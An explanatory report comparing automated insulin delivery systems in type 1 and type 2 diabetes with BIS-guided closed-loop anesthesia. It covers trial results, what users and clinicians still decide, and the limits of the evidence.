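A failed infusion site is an exception, because no command to the pump will help. If the tube under the skin has kinked or come out, the pump counts insulin that never reached the body as delivered and subtracts it from the next suggested dose, so the calculator recommends too little when the person needs more. Overriding the recommendation sends more insulin to the same failed site. Beta Bionics tells iLet users to check ketones when glucose has been above 300 mg/dL for 90 minutes or above 400 mg/dL once, and to change the site whenever they suspect it has failed. A user who notices wet skin or the smell of insulin can act well before glucose reaches those limits.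 If the clinic's plan calls for an injection, the algorithm won't account for that insulin when delivery resumes.

Some clinicians recommend workarounds. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes specialists, recommends a fasting glucose of 70 to 95 mg/dL during pregnancy. Control-IQ's lowest target range, in Sleep Activity, is 112.5 to 120, so these patients and their doctors disagree with the target but can't lower it far enough. If fasting glucose stays high, the statement suggests a manual correction or a fake carbohydrate entry before bed, based on the glucose trend. For DBLG1, another automated system, it calls for structured training in when and how to override the loop.

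## Does glucose control improve when the user decides less?

Whether glucose control improves depends on which decisions the user gives up. In three randomized trials, people whose device adjusted their insulin automatically spent about 2.5 to 3.5 more hours a day between 70 and 180 mg/dL than people in the comparison groups. Also giving up meal announcements has not improved control further in type 1 diabetes. In one small trial, people who stopped announcing meals spent about two hours less per day in that range. In another, they spent about half an hour less, which could have been chance. Some people would accept a loss of that size to avoid announcing meals, and people who already forget many of their mealtime doses may lose very little.

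### Automated dosing against ordinary treatment

Control-IQ's main trial ran for six months at seven US university centers. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to Control-IQ or a sensor-augmented pump, a pump and glucose sensor that leave dosing decisions to the user. Control-IQ users spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL than the control group. Nobody in either group had a severe low, and one person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis.

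Like other closed loops, the system helped most at night, when the user has nothing to enter. Between midnight and 6 a.m., its users' glucose was in range 76% of the time, compared with 59% for the control group. During the rest of the day, the figures were 70% and 59%.

The trial also showed a risk of letting software choose doses. In March 2019, an error was discovered in the Control-IQ software that could stop insulin for several hours or deliver a mistaken bolus when insulin restarted. The researchers turned off the automation as a precaution, and 33 participants went without it for up to four weeks. The error caused no serious adverse events. The published averages include the weeks without automation.

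iLet users make fewer decisions, since they cannot set a basal rate or choose a bolus. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet for 13 weeks, while another 107 kept their usual treatment and used a glucose sensor. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. This is good evidence that many people can manage without counting carbohydrates or choosing their own corrections. The trial provides little evidence about managing without meal announcements, because participants still made about three a day.

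The iLet's safety is harder to judge from this trial. Time below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups. There were 17.7 severe lows per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual treatment. With only 13 episodes in all, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a real increase is also possible. The iLet group also had 214 reported episodes of high glucose against 2 in the other group, nearly all due to failed infusion sets. That comparison means little because the protocol required only the iLet group to report failed sets.

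Open-source systems normally leave nearly every setting to the user. In New Zealand's CREATE trial, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues compared a modified version of AndroidAPS with a sensor-augmented pump for 24 weeks (*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, 2022). Neither group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. The researchers reported that time below 70 mg/dL stayed low with the automated system, according to Medical Xpress' *Automated insulin delivery ups time in target glucose range* (2022). Two people left the trial because of connection problems.

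The table gives the main results. The adjusted difference allows for differences between the groups at the start.

| System | Participants | Comparison group | Time in range with the system | Time in range in the comparison group | Adjusted difference | HbA1c difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | 168, aged 14–71 | Sensor-augmented pump | 61% to 71% | 59%, unchanged | 11 points | −0.33 points |
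| iLet | 326, aged 6–79 | Usual treatment with a sensor | 51% to 65% | 51% to 54% | 11 points | −0.5 points |
| AndroidAPS (CREATE) | 97, aged 7–70 | Sensor-augmented pump | 61.2% to 71.2% | 57.7% to 54.5% | 14 points | −0.5 points, including a 24-week continuation |

Glucose control improved both with a device that makes nearly every dosing decision and with one that usually leaves nearly every setting open to change. All three systems adjust insulin every few minutes, day and night, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

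Later trials of Control-IQ gave similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of seven randomized trials, found time in range 11.75 percentage points higher and HbA1c 0.38 percentage points lower. Low glucose during the day did not decrease significantly, so the daytime benefit came mainly from a reduction in high glucose.

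Records from ordinary use suggest that many people keep the system running. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021), 9,451 users spent a median of 94.2% of the time in automation over a year, with no significant decline. Users of the 670G had used automation less and less over a similar period. But the Control-IQ analysis included only people with more than 12 months of data after starting, so it left out those who gave up the system in the first year.

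### Why these trials cannot rank the systems

People using AndroidAPS in CREATE improved by 10 points, the same as those using Control-IQ. CREATE's difference between groups was 14 points partly because its comparison group got worse by about 3 points during the trial, so that difference doesn't show that the open-source software works better than Control-IQ.

Participants in the iLet trial also had more room to improve, because they began with only 51% of the day in range, against about 60% in the other two trials. But their comparison group had better treatment, since 30% already used a hybrid closed loop, most often Control-IQ. When Russell and colleagues excluded everyone who had used a hybrid system before the trial, the iLet's HbA1c advantage rose from 0.5 to 0.6 points.

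Volunteers can also differ from ordinary patients. In the Control-IQ trial, 70% of participants already wore a glucose sensor, and about 60% of those who reported household income had at least $100,000 a year. People with less money or less practice with the technology might have had different results with the same pump.

Russell and colleagues nevertheless pointed out that the iLet had lowered HbA1c by more than Control-IQ did in earlier trials. Differences between the participants may explain this. In Russell and colleagues' trial, the iLet worked better in people whose HbA1c was higher at the start, and their participants started higher than Brown and colleagues' did (7.9% with the iLet, against 7.4%). However, the hybrid systems in the comparison group would have made the iLet's advantage smaller. The published averages don't show which effect was larger. Randomly assigning people to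 one system or the other would be a much better way to compare them.

These trials also can't isolate the effect of the user's decisions, because they changed the algorithm and the user's tasks at the same time. A more direct test keeps the system the same and changes only whether people announce their meals.

### What happens when people stop announcing meals

Bellini reports a test of this kind for Vivera, the MiniMed algorithm that makes announcements optional. In the feasibility trial, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes used Vivera for three weeks while announcing every meal, three weeks while announcing none, and three weeks while announcing when they chose. Time in range averaged 82.3% with full announcement, 73.8% with none and 76.7% at will. The first gap is 8.5 percentage points, which over a day comes to

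0.085 × 24 hours = 2.04 hours

Announcing at will recovered about 42 minutes of the lost time. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% in every phase, so most of the lost time was probably spent at high glucose.

All participants went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of announcing could be mixed with other changes over time, such as the algorithm adapting to its users or the users growing less careful. The participants also had unusually good control. Their HbA1c averaged 6.9% before the trial, and they were already in range about 83% of the time on the 780G, so Vivera with full announcement only matched the system they had. Someone who starts at 55% time in range has much less to lose by giving up announcements, but the trial included too few people like that, if any, to show how they would do.

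The CLOSE-IT trial avoided the problem of order by assigning people at random. Lal and colleagues describe its preliminary results, presented at a conference in 2025. Adults with type 1 diabetes used AndroidAPS for 12 weeks and announced their meals. Half then stopped announcing meals for another 12 weeks, while the rest continued. At the end, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. The adjusted gap was 2.2 percentage points, or about 32 minutes a day.

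That met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, meaning the researchers could rule out a loss larger than a margin they had fixed in advance. It doesn't show that the two ways of using the system are equally good. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7, so the true loss from not announcing could be as much as an hour and a half a day.

Carbohydrate intake did not differ significantly between the groups in CLOSE-IT, so eating less carbohydrate apparently doesn't explain the results. The trial also excluded anyone on a low-carbohydrate diet. Such a diet would have made unannounced meals easier to handle.

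CLOSE-IT participants were in range only about 70% of the time when they announced meals, 12 percentage points below the Vivera group, so their time in range had less room to fall. Their smaller drop therefore doesn't prove that AndroidAPS handles unannounced meals better than Vivera.

Adolescents did well without announcing meals in a much shorter test, Pancreas4ALL. Sixteen of them at a residential camp tried three methods for three days each, in random order: counting carbohydrate, describing meals in rough terms, and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% with all three methods. The test was too small and short to detect a modest difference, and a camp has a more regular routine than most homes.

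Users can also simplify meal announcements instead of dropping them. In another trial that Lal and colleagues describe, 32 adults using AndroidAPS entered every meal as 50 grams of carbohydrate, whatever they ate. They took a fixed dose based on their usual meal size, plus a correction if their glucose was high. Their glucose was in range 79% of the time, against 73% on conventional treatment without automation. The trial didn't compare fixed entries with careful counting on the same system, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy helps. But it suggests that people who count carbohydrates badly can still benefit from automation.

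### Why unannounced meals remain difficult

If the user doesn't announce a meal, the algorithm has to infer it from rising glucose. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that do this. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes, which is a problem because insulin acts slowly. In one of the studies, detection took 40 minutes, and people spent less time in their target glucose range than with a hybrid system and announced meals.

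Meal-detection algorithms also make mistakes. Across the studies, the median sensitivity was 88%, meaning that an algorithm detected 88 of every 100 meals. The median precision was 93%, so 7 of every 100 detections were false. For someone who eats 21 meals a week, that would mean about two or three missed meals and one or two false detections. A missed meal leaves glucose high for longer, while a false detection can trigger insulin delivery with no food to offset it. Much of this evidence comes from computer simulations, which generally produced more false detections than tests in people.

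Some controllers respond to rising glucose without trying to identify meals. They still depend on the sensor, and Lal and colleagues warn that a sensor change just before or during a rise in glucose leaves the system without the data it needs. A user who normally doses for meals would take insulin for the food anyway, but one who has stopped doing so may have to notice the problem and intervene.

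In January 2026, Lal and colleagues wrote that no manufacturer had clearance to sell a system for use without meal announcements. People who wanted one had to use open-source software with the OpenAPS algorithm and adjust its many settings, a job that few specialists knew well.

### Type 2 diabetes

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin and may also make too little of it. Many people manage the condition without insulin, but some need injections or a pump. Researchers have tested both hybrid systems and systems that don't require users to enter any meal information in people who need insulin.

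CamAPS HX is a fully closed-loop relative of CamAPS FX. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a review, describes a trial of the app in 26 adults who needed dialysis and were 68 years old on average. Each spent 20 days using the app and 20 days on conventional insulin treatment, in random order. Their glucose was in range 52.8% of the time with the app and 37.7% without it, a difference of 3.6 hours a day. They spent very little time below 70 mg/dL on either treatment (medians of 0.1% and 0.2%). One person had a severe low during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

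On average, these patients met the 2019 consensus goals for frail people, both for time in range and for low glucose, although their 52.8% time in range would be poor for a healthy 30-year-old. Most of them also said they spent less time managing their diabetes with the app.

During conventional treatment, the participants wore a sensor whose readings they could not see. Part of the app's advantage may have come from seeing the readings rather than from automated dosing. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, used the same kind of control in people whose HbA1c initially averaged 9.0%. A comparison with a control group that could see its readings would be a harder test of the algorithm.

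Hybrid systems are also available to people with type 2 diabetes. Bellini reports that the FDA cleared twiist for adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes in October 2026. In a 13-week trial with 307 participants, time in range rose from 57% to 73% and HbA1c fell by 0.7 points, with no severe lows. These changes are measured from the start of the trial, and people often manage their diabetes better once they join a study, so the pump may not account for all of the improvement.

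Insulet is developing a system for type 2 diabetes that goes further than Omnipod 5 by requiring no settings, meal announcements or manual boluses from the user, according to danatech's *Technology Horizon*. A pivotal trial began enrolling in 2026, and the company hopes to start selling the system in 2028. BriefGlance's *Insulet Unveils New System to Automate Type 2 Diabetes Care* reports the company's results from an earlier study in New Zealand, in which people using the final version of the algorithm were in range 68% of the time, 24 percentage points more than on their previous injections. This comparison again can't separate the algorithm's effect from any benefit of joining a trial.

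Because such a system has no settings to program, a family doctor's practice could start patients on it without a diabetes specialist. Both the clinic and the patient would then make fewer decisions.

### The 2026 roadmap

In October 2026, Brynn Marks of the diabetes charity Breakthrough T1D (formerly JDRF) and her coauthors published a roadmap for fully closed loops in type 1 diabetes. It updates one that the charity issued in 2009 and revised in 2015. Bellini explains that, under the roadmap, a system can use any technology that works without mandatory announcements from the user, and is judged by its results.

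The glucose standard is time in tight range, the share of the day between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Marks and her coauthors chose it because recent evidence links it to damage in small blood vessels more closely than it links ordinary time in range. A Class 3 system must keep people in tight range for more than 50% of the day, roughly equivalent to 70% in the ordinary range. Class 2 requires more than 70%, and Class 1 more than 90%, or 21.6 hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL must stay under 1%, about 14 minutes a day.

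Class 1a adds 30 minutes of moderate exercise during which glucose must never go below 54. In HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), Marks says that fear of lows keeps many people with type 1 diabetes from exercising. The classification requires the test only of the top tier because it is still somewhat aspirational, but the test is easier than the walk after dinner in the earlier example. Participants start in tight range and have eaten no carbohydrate for two hours, which limits the insulin on board. Someone who walks straight after a meal has most of the mealtime insulin still to come.

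The roadmap gives people's own reports of distress and quality of life the same weight as glucose. Trials must enroll a representative group, so a manufacturer can't qualify by testing its system only on highly engaged people who eat little carbohydrate. Participants who score poorly at the start must improve meaningfully, and those already doing well must not get worse.

By these standards, Vivera's 73.8% without announcements roughly meets the Class 3 level for glucose, and CLOSE-IT's 66% is probably below it. But the Vivera trial could not meet the whole standard, because its participants were not representative and nobody has yet tested how the three ways of announcing affect the burden on users.

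Marks and her coauthors also accept that some people may still want to take boluses for meals, as HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) reports. Under their definition, a fully closed loop can still let users act, even though it doesn't require them to.

CamAPS HX can already run without users announcing meals or taking boluses for them. In the trial behind *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, the researchers advised participants to use it that way. Participants could still set the glucose target and use Boost or Ease-off, and they had a bolus calculator for safety. According to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, adolescents in a similar trial also had Boost and Ease-off, but the researchers told them not to use either routinely.

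Some systems that may try to meet the roadmap's standards use neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of relying only on rules an engineer has written. Bellini reports that such systems are now in phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before an application for approval. They don't need a second hormone or an extra drug, but it is uncertain how fast they can adapt when a person's activity changes from day to day. The Norwegian 780G users had trouble with such changes. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026) lists early trial results for another AI-driven system, the University of Virginia's AIDANET.

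Another approach is to use GLP-1 drugs, which reduce the rise in glucose after eating and so make meals easier for any algorithm to handle. Many people take these drugs for diabetes or weight loss, but they cause stomach and bowel side effects, so the user would trade some of the burden of managing meals for the burden of those effects.

### Who gains and who loses

People with high glucose have the most to gain from handing over insulin dosing decisions. In the iLet trial, the HbA1c advantage was 0.7 percentage points among participants who started above 7.0%, compared with 0.5 among all participants.

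The iLet also reduced the variation in time in range between users. The standard deviation fell from 19 percentage points to 9 in the iLet group, but only from 20 to 17 in the comparison group. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, the middle two thirds of iLet users spent between 32% and 70% of the time in range at the start, and between 56% and 74% during the trial. The bottom of that band rose by 24 points and the top by only 4. These figures don't show what happened to each person, but they fit Beta Bionics' warning that some people with tight control see their average glucose rise.

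A system without announcements could also help people who rarely dose for meals, like the one in ten Control-IQ users mentioned earlier. They don't announce every meal now, so they shouldn't be compared with the Vivera users who reached 82.3% time in range with full announcement. If time in range rose steadily with the share of meals announced, someone who announced half would be at about 78%. By giving up the rest, they would lose about an hour a day in range, instead of the two hours lost by someone who had announced every meal. Lal and colleagues note that younger people often have trouble entering every meal accurately, so many of them may be in this position.

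People who count carbohydrates well and dose on time stand to lose the most glucose control if they stop announcing meals. The Vivera participants were such people, and even without announcements they averaged more than the usual goal of 70% of time in range. Whether the extra two hours in range are worth the work of announcing meals is partly a medical question, because more time in range lowers the risk of complications. It also depends on how the person wants to spend their day.

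Giving up control can be hard for people whose insulin needs exceed what the device allows. Two children in the iLet trial had long periods of high glucose even though the pump was giving the most insulin its algorithm permitted. Their doctors prescribed long-acting insulin to use alongside the pump.

Automation's effect on daily burden is less certain than its effect on glucose. Lal and colleagues report that commercial automated systems reduce the mental burden of diabetes compared with injections or a pump without automation, but each further step of automation doesn't necessarily bring more relief. The 670G users with the best control found giving up decisions itself tiring. The roadmap's requirement that people who are already doing well not get worse is meant to protect this group.

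Bellini expects clinicians to keep matching patients with systems and teaching patients to recognize a failed infusion site. If clinicians spend less of each visit on glucose, they may have more time for blood pressure, cholesterol and other risks.

Optional announcements could suit both the people who want to dose for meals and those who don't. AndroidAPS users can already choose at each meal whether to enter an exact carbohydrate count, a rough estimate or nothing. This works partly because the software doesn't learn from their announcements, so inconsistent ones don't train it incorrectly. The iLet does learn each meal dose from earlier announcements, so a person who announces only some meals gives the algorithm less data.

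## What does closed-loop anesthesia leave to the anesthesiologist, and does it work better?

Closed-loop anesthesia automatically adjusts the dose of propofol many times an hour as the patient's brain waves change. Some systems also control an opioid painkiller and a muscle relaxant. The anesthesiologist still chooses the target, manages breathing and blood pressure, and can return the pumps to manual mode at any time. In randomized trials, these systems keep the bispectral index (BIS) closer to its target than anesthesiologists do by hand, but the evidence that patients recover better is much weaker.

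### From a drug model to a brain-wave reading

Anesthesia has three levels of automation, in which the machine holds steady a calculated drug concentration, a measured drug concentration, or an estimate of the drug's effect.

Target-controlled infusion (TCI) pumps hold a calculated drug concentration. Nobody measures the actual concentration during surgery, so a patient who clears propofol unusually slowly may have 4 micrograms per milliliter of blood while the pump displays 3.

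An anesthesia machine can measure an inhaled anesthetic in the patient's breath. The concentration at the end of each breath out, called the end-tidal concentration, is close to that in the blood leaving the lungs. GE's Et Control software uses this measurement for closed-loop control. According to GE Healthcare (2022), the anesthesiologist sets targets for oxygen and anesthetic and enters fewer settings by hand. The *Technology overview* from NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, explains that the system samples gas from the patient's airway. It works with desflurane, isoflurane or sevoflurane, one at a time.

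If the anesthesiologist sets a target of 2% sevoflurane in the exhaled gas, the machine must at first supply more than 2% because the patient's tissues absorb a lot of it. As absorption slows, the machine reduces the supply, which the anesthesiologist would otherwise do by turning a dial. But the machine controls only the drug's concentration, not its effect. A concentration that suits a healthy 40-year-old may be far too high for a frail 85-year-old, and the machine will hold it in either patient.

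A BIS-guided system adjusts the dose according to the drug's effect on the brain, as far as BIS measures it. If two patients need different concentrations of propofol to reach a BIS of 50, the controller can find the right dose for each, even if nobody knows it in advance.

### One control cycle

Many of these systems use a version of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula that also controls some insulin pumps. For propofol, with e standing for BIS minus the target, it can take this form:

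propofol concentration = B + K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past e) + K_D·(rate of change of BIS)

B is the starting concentration. Take a patient with a target of 50 and a B of 2.5 µg/ml. The surgeon's first cut has pushed BIS up to 62, so e is 12. BIS has averaged 5 points above target for the past four minutes, which makes the sum of past errors 20, and it is rising by 3 points a minute. With illustrative K values of 0.03, 0.005 and 0.05, the controller orders

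2.5 + (0.03 × 12) + (0.005 × 20) + (0.05 × 3) = 3.11 µg/ml

The pump infuses faster to reach the new concentration. Two minutes later, BIS is down to 56 and falling by 3 points a minute, and the sum of past errors has grown to 38. The next order is

2.5 + (0.03 × 6) + (0.005 × 38) − (0.05 × 3) = 2.72 µg/ml

The controller has reversed nearly two thirds of the increase while BIS is still above target, because the fall in BIS indicates that the extra propofol is working. If it cut back only once BIS reached 50, the drug already in the body would push BIS well below 50.

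When BIS settles at 50, the error and the trend are both zero, but the sum of past errors is now 44. The concentration therefore stays at 2.72 µg/ml instead of returning to 2.5. This lets the controller adapt to a patient who needs more propofol during surgery than before it.

Actual systems vary this scheme. The system in *Titration of propofol for anesthetic induction and maintenance* (Liu, Chazot and colleagues, 2006) used only the error and the trend. According to *Robotic Anesthesia*, CLADS, a system tested in India, also considers how long the infusion has been running.

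A system that also controls remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, must set two doses from one BIS reading. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (2020), Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues used a controller that changes only remifentanil when BIS is slightly off target, and both drugs when it is further off. The rule is based on the assumption that BIS changes during surgery because painful stimulation gets stronger or weaker.

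ACTIVA, an Italian system, gives remifentanil in proportion to propofol. In *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (2024), Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues fixed the ratio at 2 micrograms of remifentanil per milligram of propofol. If the controller raises propofol from 400 to 500 milligrams an hour, remifentanil rises from 800 to 1,000 micrograms an hour. Outside that study, the anesthesiologist can change the ratio during the operation.

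### What the anesthesiologist still decides

The anesthesiologist decides how deeply the patient will be anesthetized by choosing the BIS target, usually about 50, and the controller would maintain a target of 35 just as it would 50.

Pain relief is harder to automate than unconsciousness. Schiavo and colleagues point out that no reliable measure of it exists, which is why the opioid often stays under manual control. In the Chinese trial *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, the machine adjusted propofol while the anesthesiologist set the opioid remifentanil by clinical judgment. Muscle relaxation is easier to automate because a monitor can stimulate a nerve and measure how strongly the muscle twitches. The same trial automated delivery of the muscle relaxant rocuronium in both groups.

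In most of these systems, the anesthesiologist still manages blood pressure. If a patient's BIS is 58 and above its target, a controller that uses only BIS will give more propofol even while blood pressure is falling, and the added propofol can lower the pressure further. The anesthesiologist, who would like to give less, then has to decide whether to accept the propofol and give a drug that raises blood pressure, choose a higher BIS target, or switch to manual mode.

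Joosten and colleagues automated more of the work than most research teams, with three separate loops, one for propofol and remifentanil, one for intravenous fluid and one for ventilation. The fluid controller gave 100 milliliters at a time when it calculated that the fluid would make the heart pump more blood with each beat. Anesthesiologists could start or stop these doses and give extra fluid outside the loop if the patient bled suddenly. They still chose the drugs for low blood pressure and adjusted the muscle relaxant by hand.

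The staff also place the breathing tube and decide when to remove it. In the Chinese trial, they removed it once the patient was conscious, responded to them, breathed without help and had recovered muscle strength.

### How often anesthesiologists stepped in

Anesthesia trial reports give much less detail about takeovers than insulin pump studies do. The Chinese trial let anesthesiologists give drugs manually or switch off the automation whenever they needed to. Its results include the number of dose changes per hour but not how often anesthesiologists switched off the automation. Schiavo and colleagues report that ACTIVA started and maintained anesthesia automatically in all 139 patients.

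Joosten and colleagues' system limited propofol to between 0.5 and 3 µg/ml and remifentanil to between 3 and 8 ng/ml. Anesthesiologists overrode the upper limit for propofol in 9 of the 45 closed-loop patients and for remifentanil in 13, each time to keep BIS between 40 and 60. No patient needed more than one override. If no patient is counted under both drugs, anesthesiologists overrode a limit in 22 patients, or about half.

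In those cases the anesthesiologists were lifting a safety limit that the designers had set too low for the patient, not rejecting the algorithm's output. The controller in the worked example would have reached the same limit, since its output was 3.11 µg/ml. A limit that clinicians have to lift so often may be too low, but it does involve a clinician before the system gives an unusually high dose.

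The number of takeovers in a trial also depends on which patients the researchers analyze. The Chinese trial excluded some patients because of false BIS signals, very short operations or operating errors. A false signal is a likely reason to take over from the machine, so excluding patients who had one could make the automation look more dependable than it would be in routine use. But the trial excluded only a few patients, and more of them came from the manual group.

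### How well the systems hold BIS

In an early French trial, Liu and colleagues compared automatic and manual control of propofol in 164 patients at several hospitals, while anesthesiologists in both groups adjusted remifentanil by hand. By 2011 the team had automated both drugs and tested the system in a randomized trial of 196 patients, according to Becker's ASC's *Closed loop system improves adjustment of anesthesia levels*. Patients in the automated group had a BIS between 40 and 60 for more of the operation, had their breathing tubes removed sooner, and received more remifentanil. HealthDay's *Automated Propofol and Remifentanil Delivery Effective* notes that the hospital and several of the researchers held a patent on the controller.

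*Evaluation of a novel closed-loop total intravenous anaesthesia drug delivery system* (Hemmerling, Arbeid and colleagues, 2013) reports a 186-patient trial of a system that controls three drugs automatically. The system used the bispectral index (BIS), a brain-wave measure, to adjust propofol, and a separate score, the Analgoscore, to adjust pain relief, so it did not have to estimate pain from brain waves.

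In India, *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016) tested CLADS at six sites. China's CONCERT-CL system has had trials in adults, and *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (Hua, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested it in children aged 1 to 6. The table compares these results with ACTIVA's. The first three rows show averages, and the ACTIVA row shows a median. The CLADS row shows time within 10 points of the target, and the others show time with BIS between 40 and 60.

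| System | Patients | Automated drugs in the closed-loop group | Time in BIS range, closed loop | Time in BIS range, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLADS, adults | 242 | Propofol | 81.4% | 55.3% |
| CONCERT-CL, adults | 175 | Propofol, rocuronium | 84.1% | 79.9% |
| CONCERT-CL, ages 1–6 | 119 | Propofol | 79.9% | 73.6% |
| ACTIVA, adults | 139 | Propofol, remifentanil | 79.4% | No comparison group |

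The closed-loop results are all within 5 percentage points of each other, while the manual results range from 55% to 80%. So the size of the advantage depends mainly on how well the anesthesiologists in the comparison group did. In the adult CONCERT-CL trial, the anesthesiologists were all experienced and used TCI pumps, and automation added only 4 points. In the CLADS trial, manual control varied significantly between sites, while automatic control did not. A closed loop may therefore help most in hospitals where manual control is least consistent.

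ACTIVA's results are harder to judge. Schiavo and colleagues conclude that it compares favorably with two earlier systems, but its patients spent less time in range than patients on the earlier systems, whose medians were 85% and 88%, and more time below 40. ACTIVA did start anesthesia faster, in a median of 1.7 minutes compared with more than 4 for the others. The comparison can't show which controller is best because all of ACTIVA's patients were having plastic surgery and one of the other systems used a different brain-wave index.

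Automated systems also change doses much more often than anesthesiologists do. CONCERT-CL adjusted propofol 31.6 times an hour in adults, or about once every two minutes, compared with 6.8 times for anesthesiologists. In the children's trial, the figures were about 21 and 5. Few anesthesiologists could make that many changes by hand and still attend to everything else.

The largest summary of this research, Eichhorn's (2026) *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, appeared in April 2026 and describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Closed-loop control increased the time within 10 points of the BIS target by 17.6%. It reduced the time below 40, where anesthesia is deeper than intended, and did not change the time above 60. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* reports about 20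 more minutes near the target in a two-hour operation and a 17.2% reduction in deep anesthesia.

Nearly all the extra time in the target range therefore came from time when patients would otherwise have been too deeply anesthetized. Anesthesiologists have good reason to err toward deeper anesthesia, because waking during surgery is a disaster for everyone involved, while patients who spend half an hour at a BIS of 37 usually show no obvious harm. The controllers removed much of this excess depth without making light anesthesia more common. Whether patients benefit depends on how much harm the excess depth was doing.

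### A controller graded on its own reading

Trials usually judge these systems by time in the BIS range or by a global score, which combines several measures:

global score = (typical error + wobble) / share of time in range

The typical error is the median distance from the target, as a percentage of the target. Wobble measures how much the error varies within one patient. In the CLADS trial, the typical error was 10% (5 BIS points) with automation and 18% (9 points) by hand. The averages give a score, where lower is better, of about (10 + 9) / 0.814 = 23 with automation and (18 + 10) / 0.553 = 51 by hand.

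Every term in this formula is calculated from BIS, the same number the controller is built to hold steady. An anesthesiologist who lets BIS drift to 63 because the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low gets a worse score for what may be the right decision. If the BIS reading is wrong, a controller can score very well while giving the wrong dose.

BIS can read too high or too low. The sensor sits on the forehead and also picks up electrical activity from muscle, which tends to raise the reading. Suppose muscle activity raises the reading of a properly anesthetized patient from 50 to 62. The controller in the worked example would give more propofol than the patient needs, which might lower their blood pressure. A muscle relaxant can lower the reading in a patient who is only lightly anesthetized, and the controller may then cut propofol for someone who cannot move to show that they are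 waking up.

Ketamine can raise BIS while adding to the anesthesia, so a controller may respond to it with propofol the patient doesn't need. Nitrous oxide also adds to the anesthesia but has little effect on BIS. Surgery can raise BIS if the patient has too little opioid, and a controller that can give only propofol will respond with a drug that does little for pain.

Designers have added some protection against false readings. The controller that Joosten and colleagues used checks signal quality and muscle activity as well as BIS. CONCERT-CL can hold the propofol concentration steady when the BIS signal is disturbed. These measures help with noise that the monitor can detect, but they can't correct a clean signal that misrepresents the patient's state.

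Even an accurate BIS would not show for certain whether a patient is conscious. In some studies, researchers use a cuff to keep muscle relaxant out of one forearm, then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. Some patients respond during standard general anesthesia, usually without remembering it later. Patients so rarely remember being awake that trials of closed loops have been far too small to compare how often it happens.

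Heart rate and blood pressure are a fairer test, since a BIS-guided controller doesn't aim at them. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems*, a review of 20 studies with 1,402 people, found that heart rate stayed in the desired range 90.9% of the time with closed loops and 86.6% with manual control, while blood pressure did so 88.2% and 85.1% of the time. These gains are small. In a two-hour operation, they amount to about five more minutes in range for heart rate and four for blood pressure. In the 2026 meta-analysis, closed loops made no difference to the use of drugs that raise blood pressure.

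### Do patients recover better?

Patients wake up slightly sooner with closed-loop control, but a minute or two hardly matters after a two-hour operation. In the 2026 meta-analysis, staff could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes earlier. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, an older review by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, found that recovery after propofol was 1.3 minutes shorter, and rated the evidence for most outcomes as low or very low in certainty. Neither CONCERT-CL trial found a significant difference.

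More importantly, avoiding deep anesthesia may protect the brain. Some older patients become confused after surgery, a condition called delirium, and some have trouble with memory or attention for months. Joosten and colleagues tested whether automation could prevent these problems in 90 patients aged 60 and over at a Brussels hospital. Half had the three closed loops and half had manual care. A week after surgery, the median patient had lost 1 point on a 30-point cognitive test with manual care and none with automation, a statistically significant difference.

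That result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for slight differences in the groups' starting scores. The adjusted advantage was 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 1.6. The median score was 27 in both groups before surgery, after a week and after three months. More detailed cognitive tests also showed no difference. When critics suggested that the technology had made no difference, the researchers agreed that this was a possible reading of their results.

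The trial has other weaknesses. Three of the investigators, experts in the system, treated every patient in the automated group, while colleagues outside the study treated the rest. Patients in the automated group also all had an arterial catheter and continuous blood-flow monitoring, which were optional for the others. Because three loops ran at once, it is impossible to tell which one produced any benefit. Time spent below a BIS of 40 correlated only weakly with cognitive decline (r = 0.22, or about 5% of the variation).

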